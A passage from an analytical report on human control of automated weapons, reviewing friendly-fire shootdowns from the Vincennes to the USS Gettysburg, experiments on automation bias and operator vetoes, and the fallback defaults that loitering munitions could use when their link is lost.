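The Vincennes used Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Its data showed an aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, perhaps to attack the ship. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Captain Will Rogers then ordered two missiles fired at the airliner, which was nine miles away. Aegis did not choose the target or fire on its own.

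In the first official account, the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports.

Some of the crew also reported a friend-or-foe code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to Snopes, the consoles all showed another code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The crew called the aircraft four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one, but did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner would have been most likely to answer. They took the silence as a sign of hostility.

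The Vincennes fired its missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. That is a short time for such a decision, but someone could have read the altitude twice to see whether it was rising. Only seconds before the Vincennes fired, another American warship, USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned its attention elsewhere, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

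*Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays that show approaching targets. The display changes suggest that the equipment was partly at fault even though its data were right. A crew under stress needs to see at a glance whether an aircraft is climbing.

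People made every important decision aboard the Vincennes, and they became more confident in their mistake as they talked to one another. Keeping a person in the loop may therefore not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

### Ukraine International Flight 752, 8 January 2020

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. *Meaning-less Human Control* includes this case, Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns in its study of operators' role in targeting decisions.

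According to Iran's investigators, the crew of a mobile air-defence battery had moved it and failed to realign its radar, so the display showed the airliner approaching from the wrong direction. The operator tried to report the target to the command post, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired without the required approval, and fired again within about half a minute. A Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

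If this account is right, the rules set a sensible default of holding fire unless a superior approved, but nothing in the equipment enforced it. The operator, who believed that a cruise missile was seconds away, fired without approval. However, Iran was investigating its own forces, and Canada, which had many citizens aboard, rejected the Iranian report as incomplete.

### The USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

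The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defence in the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea. Carrier aircraft had attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than expected. As jets returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired at both.

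The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025.

Much of the ship's equipment was in poor condition. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of trouble with the friend-or-foe system and with Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its main radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead had problems too.

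People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they labelled the two jets "unknown". The sailors on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system was faulty. This was dangerous because a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy when the system is faulty. The Patriot crew had also wrongly taken the Tornado's missing reply as a sign that it was an enemy.

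The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, but noted that the captain understood the situation poorly and that the team could not restore that understanding.

According to the investigation quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident but failed to speak up forcefully enough. The article also reports that the investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

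Around the time of the launches, the strike group's lawyer, aboard the carrier, noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, and the staff officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that an admiral supervises through "command by negation", meaning that subordinates go ahead unless the admiral objects. The engagement therefore continued when the carrier's staff were slow to react.

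According to Eyer, one operator on the Gettysburg received a friendly reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer system. Somebody on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but did not insist. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the rest. They do fit the investigators' conclusion that the correct identification was available but did not reach the captain.

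The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stressed a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the Navy also found that the friend-or-foe problem affected other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone.

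### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six people aboard ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase many readers would take to mean a missile battery.

Within a day, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one crewed Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single fighter had shot down all three F-15s. That claim was still uncorroborated in June, when Binnie (2026) reported an Iranian version in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire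 shootdowns*. Three men presented as Iranian pilots said on state television that their low-level raid on an American camp in Kuwait had caused the confusion.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that in September the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire. Central Command said in March that it was investigating the cause, but no findings appear to have been published by early December. Nobody outside the inquiry knows what the Kuwaiti pilot saw, how long the pilot had to decide, or whether anyone on the ground gave an order.

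If the reports about the fighter are right, the case is a useful comparison because no automated battery was involved. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a fighter pilot should first send a friend-or-foe query and, if there is no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by eye. The fighter pilot may have shot down three friendly aircraft despite being able to check by eye, which air-defence operators usually cannot do.

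The same thing may have happened again on 4 December 2026, when the United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Friendly fire is much older than automation, and a wrong shot by an automated weapon does not by itself prove that a person would have done better.

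### Failures of the machine, the person and the handover

Most of these accidents combined several kinds of failure. A machine fails when it gives a wrong label or a false track, or stops working. A person fails when they misread good information or make a bad decision based on it. The handover fails when a person does not get the information or authority they need, or does not know what the machine is about to do.

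| Case | Machine | Person | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Overly broad criteria labelled a descending jet a missile; the jet's transponder was faulty | Crew fired without waiting, as trained | Battery lacked the codes and links it needed to check the label |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Director forgot or did not know the firing mode (Hawley's account) | An order to prepare the launchers released an automatic launch |
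| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Data correct, displays poor enough for the Navy to change them | Crew misread altitude, speed and identification code | USS Sides reached the right judgement too late to help |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Radar gave the wrong direction after the crew failed to realign it | Operator fired without approval | Message to the command post did not get through |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty friend-or-foe system and data network | Captain misjudged the information available | Watch did not know about the faults; warnings did not produce a cease-fire |
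| Kuwait, 2026 | Not known | Probably a pilot's misidentification | Not known |

The handover column is the one that a scheme of levels might improve, since levels are meant to settle who does what. The published accounts of the Patriot and Gettysburg cases contain nothing like a car's request to intervene, so the handover could begin only if a person became suspicious. The people best placed to become suspicious were often elsewhere, such as on another ship or at a headquarters.

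Extra time would also have helped less than the engagement times suggest. Ten seconds, if the Iranian figure is right, was too short for almost any check. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, the crew of the Vincennes had several, and those involved in the Gettysburg shootdown had enough time, according to the Navy. They needed a reason to doubt what they believed and a quick way to test it. Laboratory work on automation bias may explain why crews so rarely have such doubts, though the Vincennes crew went wrong even though its machine had the correct information.

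The 2003 cases also suggest that a hurried fix can create a new way to fail. Commanders added the standby rule to prevent another shootdown like the Tornado's, but ten days later the rule helped cause a launch when the order was only to get ready. Anyone who adds a human check to an automatic weapon should make sure the control used for the check does nothing else.

### Errors that nobody counts

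These cases can't support an estimate of how often human control fails. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistaken. Calculating how often the software misclassified aircraft, or how often crews failed to catch its mistakes, would also require data on the times when a false target appeared and nobody fired.

Patriot may have produced a great many false tracks that never led to a launch. The Texas television station CBS-11 (2004), whose reporters were with a Patriot unit in Kuwait before the invasion, reported that there had been hundreds of false missile tracks and that the Army's published account of Patriot's war record did not acknowledge them. If the number is roughly right, nearly all of them ended without a launch. This could be because crews were alert, because the rules of engagement prevented firing,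 or because most false tracks disappeared before anyone could shoot. These explanations have very different implications for human fallback, and the number alone is not enough to tell which is right. The station's account needs some caution, because it also reported that the Tornado had appeared as a ballistic missile, which the British inquiry contradicts.

Correct decisions to fire are underreported too. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the night of the Gettysburg incident. A proper failure rate would need to include every real missile that crews shot down and every friendly aircraft that they examined and left alone. Navies have little reason to publish records of the friendly aircraft, and an enemy could learn from much of the other data how well the defences work.

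An averted error sometimes becomes public because it was part of a larger incident. The Gettysburg targeted a third friendly aircraft that night but held its fire, which the public learned only because the Navy was investigating the other two cases. Earlier in the same campaign, in February 2024, a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, and no operator caught the error. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

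## Experiments on operators' judgement of machine advice

In a laboratory, researchers know which machine advice is wrong, so they can measure how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Both rates matter for an operator who approves or vetoes a weapon's targets. An operator who rejects one in ten of the targets the machine flagged, at random, will spare about a tenth of the friendly aircraft flagged by mistake, but will also let through about a tenth of the missiles flagged correctly. The operator improves target discrimination only by rejecting wrong flags more often than correct ones.

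### Recommendations and raw information

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people choose, under time pressure, which enemy targets to engage. One form of automation only organised the information they needed, while three others recommended decisions. The automation was right 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

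Reliable automation made people faster. When the automation that was 80 per cent reliable made a mistake, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only supplied information. At 60 per cent reliability, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy. The three researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. For an air-defence crew, that would mean a display that makes altitude, speed and course easy to read next to the label "hostile". The study had only eighteen participants, but the result makes sense because people who can see the data can check the label against it.

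### Aids that identify soldiers

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian military research project on a device that helps infantry avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft, a missing reply is ambiguous because the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder.

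As part of this project, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people decide whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, with and without such an aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants what it was. They measured how well people distinguished enemies from friends and how readily they fired. Because the researchers set the proportion of enemies and the weight given to each error, they could calculate how readily an ideal shooter would fire and judge from that whether a participant was relying on the aid too much or too little.

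Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted to it more appropriately, while the others had difficulty estimating how reliable it was. People relied on the aid when they trusted it, but their trust did not closely match its accuracy, so one person could rely on an inaccurate aid while another ignored an accurate one.

A later experiment in the project compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants told enemies from friends better when the display showed reliability as a symbol that faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the identification instead of showing the two separately. This would be a cheap improvement for many weapons if the aid's reliability in real operations were known, but a figure measured on a test range may be badly wrong there.

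The project also studied how expectations affect judgement, in an experiment where 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. When their instructions led them to expect a threat, they mistook friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies slightly more often, and they were not significantly better at recognising real enemies. The effect was marginal, but it is worrying for air defence, where crews are usually at their consoles because someone expects an attack.

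### Friendly or enemy aircraft in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from its features whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. An adviser then gave an opinion. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

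Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from an AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in about 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

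Changing an answer could be the right choice, since the advice was often correct. Participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five untimed practice rounds. That is barely better than guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to listen to an adviser. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows an AI's advice than of who would catch its errors.

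Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university, using the easier pictures, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. Across all trials, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

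The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

Military training may explain these differences, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but their study cannot establish this. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice answers correct against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for this. All the cadets attended one American academy, and they took the test three years after the civilians. Still, the result counts against the earlier paper's assumption that ordinary adults would do this task much as military personnel would.

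Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make rejecting good advice far more common than accepting bad advice. That figure is probably misleading, because the trials analysed seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice. The totals, 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which an AI should have given any advice, whether it agreed or disagreed.

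The test also differs from a veto in two ways that probably made it easier to resist the machine. Participants formed their own opinion before they heard the advice, whereas an air-defence operator often sees the label first. Participants also kept their own answer if they did nothing, whereas under a veto the machine's answer stands unless the operator acts. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system has not prompted them. These errors may matter most for a weapon in automatic mode.

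### How much of the outcome comes from the operator

An operator may approve every shot and still have almost no effect on what the weapon hits. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that effect. They call it causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to the outcome, as opposed to their assigned duties or legal liability. For a weapon that classifies targets and leaves the last word to an operator, the measure is:

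**Human share = uncertainty about whether the weapon fires, once the machine's label is known ÷ the same uncertainty before the label is known**

Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. If the weapon fires with probability p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It is one bit when firing and not firing are equally likely, and zero when the outcome is certain.

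Suppose a machine labels half of all tracks hostile and half friendly, and the operator follows 99 per cent of the labels of each kind. Before the label is known, the chance of firing is 50 per cent and the uncertainty is one bit. Once it is known, only 0.08 bits remain, so the human share is 8 per cent. If the operator follows 90 per cent of the labels, the share is 47 per cent. In both cases, the share is much larger than the proportion of labels the operator overrules.

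To predict the share for a given weapon, the model needs four inputs:

- the proportion of tracks that are real targets
- how well the machine tells targets from other objects
- how well the operator does so from separate evidence
- the value that operator and machine place on right and wrong decisions

Douer and Meyer express the ability to tell targets from non-targets as a sensitivity, the distance between the average readings for the two, measured in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a sensitivity of 1 means 69 per cent of cases are classified correctly, and a sensitivity of 2.3 means 87 per cent.

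The calculation assumes an ideal operator who weighs both sources of evidence correctly. If the machine is much better informed, this operator's own evidence is rarely strong enough to outweigh the label, so the operator nearly always follows the label and anyone who knows it can predict the outcome. The calculated human share falls below 20 per cent when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor. A low share therefore does not show that an operator is lazy, and an operator who is less well informed than the machine will usually make the results worse by overruling it more often.

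An operator can still contribute by having different priorities. In one calculation, which assumed the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share was below 10 per cent when both needed similar evidence before firing. It rose to between 40 and 50 per cent when their thresholds differed more than tenfold. An operator who thinks hitting an airliner is far worse than the software's settings imply could therefore have a real influence, even with poor information about any one track.

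The measure captures an operator's influence but not its quality, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. It also leaves out time, so the model gives the same result for approval and veto. The model also assumes that the person and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the target. An air-defence operator usually looks at a display fed by the same radar that the software uses, so the operator's real contribution is probably smaller than the model predicts.

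### Sixty students and a factory inspection

Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model's predictions in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In the first of two experiments, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors. A rectangle appeared on the screen for 30 seconds, and they had to decide from its length whether the item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. The researchers varied the overlap to make the task hard for half the students and easier for the rest. Every student did 100 trials with a weak machine and 100 with a strong one, and saw after each answer whether it was correct.

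| Student's own ability | Machine's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when a weak student worked with a strong machine. These students should have followed the light almost every time, but they kept relying on their own judgement of the rectangles. With the machine's help they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, or roughly 84 per cent correct, while the machine alone reached 2.3, or roughly 87 per cent.

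This is the opposite of automation bias, and it happened even though the students had half a minute, immediate feedback and a small financial incentive to do well. A rule that tells operators to question the machine more often could therefore do harm if they have no good evidence of their own.

### What a veto saves

A made-up example shows how much the two rejection rates matter. A machine flags 100 tracks as hostile, of which 95 are hostile and 5 are friendly. One operator has time to check each flag and rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 2 per cent of the right ones. Another is in a hurry and rejects only 10 per cent of the wrong flags. For the table, we assume the hurried operator also rejects 2 per cent of the right ones.

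| | Friendly tracks spared | Friendly tracks fired on | Hostile tracks let go |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Operator with time | 4 | 1 | about 2 |
| Hurried operator | 0.5 | 4.5 | about 2 |

Both operators have the same button and the same formal authority, but their vetoes have different results. The operator with time spares four friendly aircraft and lets about two hostile tracks through. This veto does more good than harm unless letting a missile through is more than twice as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. In every two batches of 100, the hurried operator spares one friendly aircraft and lets almost four hostile tracks through. This veto does more harm than good unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is nearly four times as bad as letting a missile through.

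The value of a veto also depends on the machine's accuracy. If one flag in 100 is wrong, the operator with time spares 0.8 friendly aircraft and lets two hostile tracks go. If 30 in 100 are wrong, the same operator spares 24 friendly aircraft and lets 1.4 hostile tracks go. A veto is therefore most valuable when the machine is often wrong. Crews need to know when that is, which is a strong argument for displaying the machine's reliability, as in the Canadian experiments.

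The 80 per cent figure is plausible for a person with independent evidence, since the West Point cadets seldom changed their judgements to follow wrong advice when they could check it against a picture. The 10 per cent figure, which represents a person with little information except the label, does not come from any experiment.

Alerts about doubtful cases could help a hurried operator spend the available time on those cases. Suppose the machine marks 20 of its 100 flags as uncertain, and these include four of the five friendly tracks. An operator who checks only those 20, as carefully as the operator who had time, spares about three friendly aircraft and lets a hostile track go only about once in three batches. This gives most of the benefit of checking all 100 flags with a fifth of the work. But the alerts have to mark the flags that are likely to be wrong. The Tornado shot down in 2003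 met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so an alert based on how well a track fits the criteria might not have marked it. There was also still little research on alerts graded by certainty when *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 study of aircraft conflict warnings, called for more.

### From volunteers to trained crews

Experiments on participants with nothing at stake probably overstate how readily professionals accept bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their own jobs found much weaker bias or none.

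The advice in the aircraft experiments, however, was wrong about half the time, while a fielded weapon might be wrong once in thousands of tracks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen a system be right for months may therefore be worse at catching its next error than a student who has just seen it fail.

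Time pressure had mixed effects in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology. It did not make people give in to wrong advice more often, but it made them rely more heavily on the AI, so their errors were worse when the AI was wrong. Time pressure also hurt performance more when people worked without the AI. The method of simulating time pressure may partly explain why people did not give in to wrong advice more often. Unlike a pathologist, who can still look at the tissue when working to a deadline, a missile crew may have no direct view of the aircraft.

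Experiments with serving soldiers tend to be small. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police fired live ammunition at friendly and threat targets, wearing goggles that dimmed their view and using an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 per cent of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had a significant effect. Live fire is much more realistic than an online survey, but infantry can look at the target for themselves, and 12 people are too few for a precise estimate of how often soldiers catch an aid's mistakes.

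The cadets are a larger group and somewhat more like the people who will command such weapons, but a cadet on an introductory course is still very different from an air-defence operator at the end of a night shift. Armies could measure the two rejection rates directly by planting wrong labels among many correct ones in crews' simulator exercises, at a realistic rate and without warning. The exercises would have to be long, because a crew that meets a wrong label every few minutes will soon start looking for them.

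## What a weapon should do when no one can take over

A Level 4 car does not need a fallback driver because it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, usually by stopping. A weapon that nobody can take over also needs a default action, but stopping is harder to define for a weapon. A gun can cease fire and stay where it is, but a munition in the air has to come down somewhere, and a ship that ceases fire may still be under attack.

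### Five possible defaults

| Default | What triggers it | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No approval, a lost link or a detected fault | Nothing | An attacker gets through, or the target escapes |
| Abort in flight | An operator's order, or a seeker that no longer recognises the target | A link for the order, time to turn away, empty ground or sea | The order comes too late, or the munition hits something else |
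| Self-destruct or disarm | A timer, low fuel, leaving the area or a long loss of the link | A clear area below and a reliable fuze | Debris hurts people, or a live warhead lies on the ground |
| Return | A lost link, low fuel or no target found | Fuel, navigation and a place to land | The munition gets lost, or its own side shoots it down |
| Wait for instructions | A lost link or doubt about the target | Fuel, safe airspace and a link that comes back | The fuel runs out first |

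Holding fire is the only default that needs no communications link, fuel or empty ground. It is enough for a gun or a launcher, but a munition already in flight also needs one of the other defaults.

A weapon in its final dive has little margin to abort. Suppose a loitering munition dives vertically at 70 m/s and can turn at about three times the acceleration of gravity. It needs roughly 160 metres of height to pull out, so an abort order that arrives in the last two seconds is too late, even over a perfect link. A seeker can also break off the attack by itself when it stops recognising its target, but not if it has locked on to the wrong object and still recognises it.

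A munition that self-destructs over a field probably harms nobody, but its debris might hurt people if it self-destructs over a town. A munition that disarms itself falls with its explosive still inside. If the fuze fails, the munition becomes unexploded ordnance, which the Department of Defense excludes from its directive on autonomous weapons.

Returning to base is perhaps the closest match to a car pulling over, but it uses a lot of fuel. A munition that can fly for an hour at 100 km/h takes 24 minutes to reach a search area 40 km away. It can then search for 36 minutes if it never comes back, but only 12 if it keeps enough fuel to return. A returning munition also has to get past its own side's air defences. The Tornado in 2003 and the two Super Hornets in 2024 were all returning when friendly crews fired at them.

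Waiting only postpones the problem, so designers would have to combine it with another fallback. A munition might circle for ten minutes, fly home if it has the fuel, and otherwise disarm itself and come down in an empty area that planners chose beforehand. UN Regulation No. 157 sets a similar order of preference for cars, which stop in their lane if they can't reach a safer place.

The enemy may remove several of these options at once. Jamming that cuts the data link can also disrupt satellite navigation, and a drone that cannot determine its position cannot fly home or to the empty area.

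A default also works only if something triggers it. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) warns that autonomous weapons may fail in ways nobody anticipated, and designers can't write a trigger for a failure they haven't thought of. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper addressed to the US Congress, argues that modern machine learning makes this worse. Engineers can in principle trace why an older system such as Patriot or Aegis produced a given output. A trained model used in surroundings unlike its training data may give confident but wrong answers, and neither the model nor its operator can be relied on to detect them. If an error goes undetected, nothing triggers the weapon to hold fire, return or wait.

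Time limits and boundaries are partial exceptions. A timer that disarms a munition after 20 minutes works even if the software has misidentified a bus as a target, but it can't prevent the munition from attacking the bus before then.

### Attack and defence

When an attacking weapon holds fire, people near the target usually come to no harm, though the attacker is worse off militarily because a lorry escapes or a radar keeps operating. Holding fire is therefore a fairly safe default for attack, but it is dangerous for defence, since an incoming missile may kill members of a ship's crew if the ship's gun doesn't fire. Firing isn't a safe default for defence either, because the target may be an airliner.

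The choice depends on what else is in the sky, as a rough calculation shows. Let P be the probability that the target is a missile.

**Firing costs fewer lives if P × deaths from holding fire > (1 − P) × deaths from a wrong shot**

Suppose a radar track is either a missile that would kill 40 sailors if it got through or an airliner with 200 people aboard. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths only if the probability that the track is a missile is above 83 per cent. If the alternative is a friendly two-seat fighter, the threshold drops to about 5 per cent. With the same radar, software and degree of doubt, firing could therefore be the better default far out at sea but not beneath an airway.

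For a loitering munition over a suspected military lorry, holding fire usually causes no deaths in the short run, so it always scores best by this measure. The formula leaves out the military disadvantage of letting the lorry go.

This arithmetic is crude because it assumes that every shot and every missile hits, and it gives equal weight to the lives of sailors, pilots and passengers. The law of war doesn't let a commander decide by adding up deaths, and few navies would shoot at a track that was 90 per cent likely to be one of their own jets, even though shooting is the better choice under the formula. The arithmetic still helps show that no single default suits all defensive weapons.

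### Airports, uncrewed ships and hunting drones

A long-range battery that protects a base near a civilian airport needs different defaults for different tracks. Its designers could let it fire by default on a ballistic missile and hold fire by default on anything that flies like an aircraft. This works as long as the software classifies the track correctly. The software that misclassified a descending Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile would also have applied the missile default to it.

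Such a battery may do better to postpone the automatic shot. It can wait until the target reaches the latest launch range without losing its chance of a first interception, and in the meantime the system may reclassify the track, as it probably would have done with the Tornado. But the battery may lose its second shot by waiting, and if several missiles arrive together, it can't delay every launch to the last moment. Postponing the shot therefore makes more sense against a lone aircraft, for which the earlier estimate gave about three minutes of decision time, than against a salvo.

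Protecting an uncrewed ship counts as defence, but because nobody is aboard, holding fire is nearly as safe a default as it is for an attacking weapon, unless the ship is protecting people. US policy doesn't distinguish between crewed and uncrewed ships in this way. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the Pentagon's directive, Scharre (2023) points out that the exemption from senior review would cover even an Aegis system on an uncrewed vessel. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012.

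Drones that search for targets of opportunity are offensive weapons, so holding fire should be safe for bystanders unless the attack would protect people. If the drone is searching for artillery that is shelling a town, any gun it doesn't attack may be used to kill more people. That harm is less certain than the harm from letting a missile hit a ship, because the drone may not have found the right gun, and other weapons may be able to attack the gun later.

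The more serious objection to holding fire is that the enemy can exploit it. If every drone goes home when it loses its link, a jammer becomes a complete defence against drones. ARI accepts that autonomy can determine whether a weapon in a jammed area continues its mission or "goes inert", and calls this the strongest operational case for removing people from the immediate loop. It adds that these are exactly the conditions in which there is no human fail-safe. The Congressional Research Service likewise says that lethal autonomous weapons are expected to be used where communications are degraded or denied.

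### What current drones do without a link

Some drones already have a sixth default, which is to carry on.

| Weapon | Behaviour without a link | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, Israel | Finds and attacks radar transmitters | Well established |
| Switchblade 600 (earlier versions), United States | Pursues a target that its operator has already selected | Capability established; operators mostly flew it themselves until the final dive |
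| Operation Spiderweb drones, Ukraine | Correct their course and pick out targets within groups that operators selected | The raid is established; how many drones finished alone is not publicly known |
| V2U, Russia | Reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets | The claim of full autonomy rests on Ukrainian intelligence |
| Kargu-2, Turkey | Reportedly attacked in Libya without a data link | A UN report described this; the maker disputes that the drone acted autonomously |

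The Harpy shows that this behaviour is not new. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters, and Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Losing a link makes little difference to the Harpy because it needs no instructions after launch. Its safety depends on what it identifies as a target. It can compare a radar transmitter's signal with a stored description, which is a much narrower task than distinguishing a military lorry from a civilian one. But it can't determine from a matching signal who is standing beside the transmitter.

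The V2U would be a bigger step if the reports are right. Russia deployed it in February 2025, according to Just Security, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. Its sensors and software reportedly let it find, choose and attack targets by itself where radio control is impossible. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it is not a neutral source, but it is also the country most likely to have wreckage to examine. Good wreckage would show what the drone can do, but it might not show whether Russian crews let it choose targets freely or gave it a particular target before launch.

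In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal, use onboard vision to identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. If a drone lost its signal on the way to a row of parked bombers, it could finish an attack that a person had already chosen.

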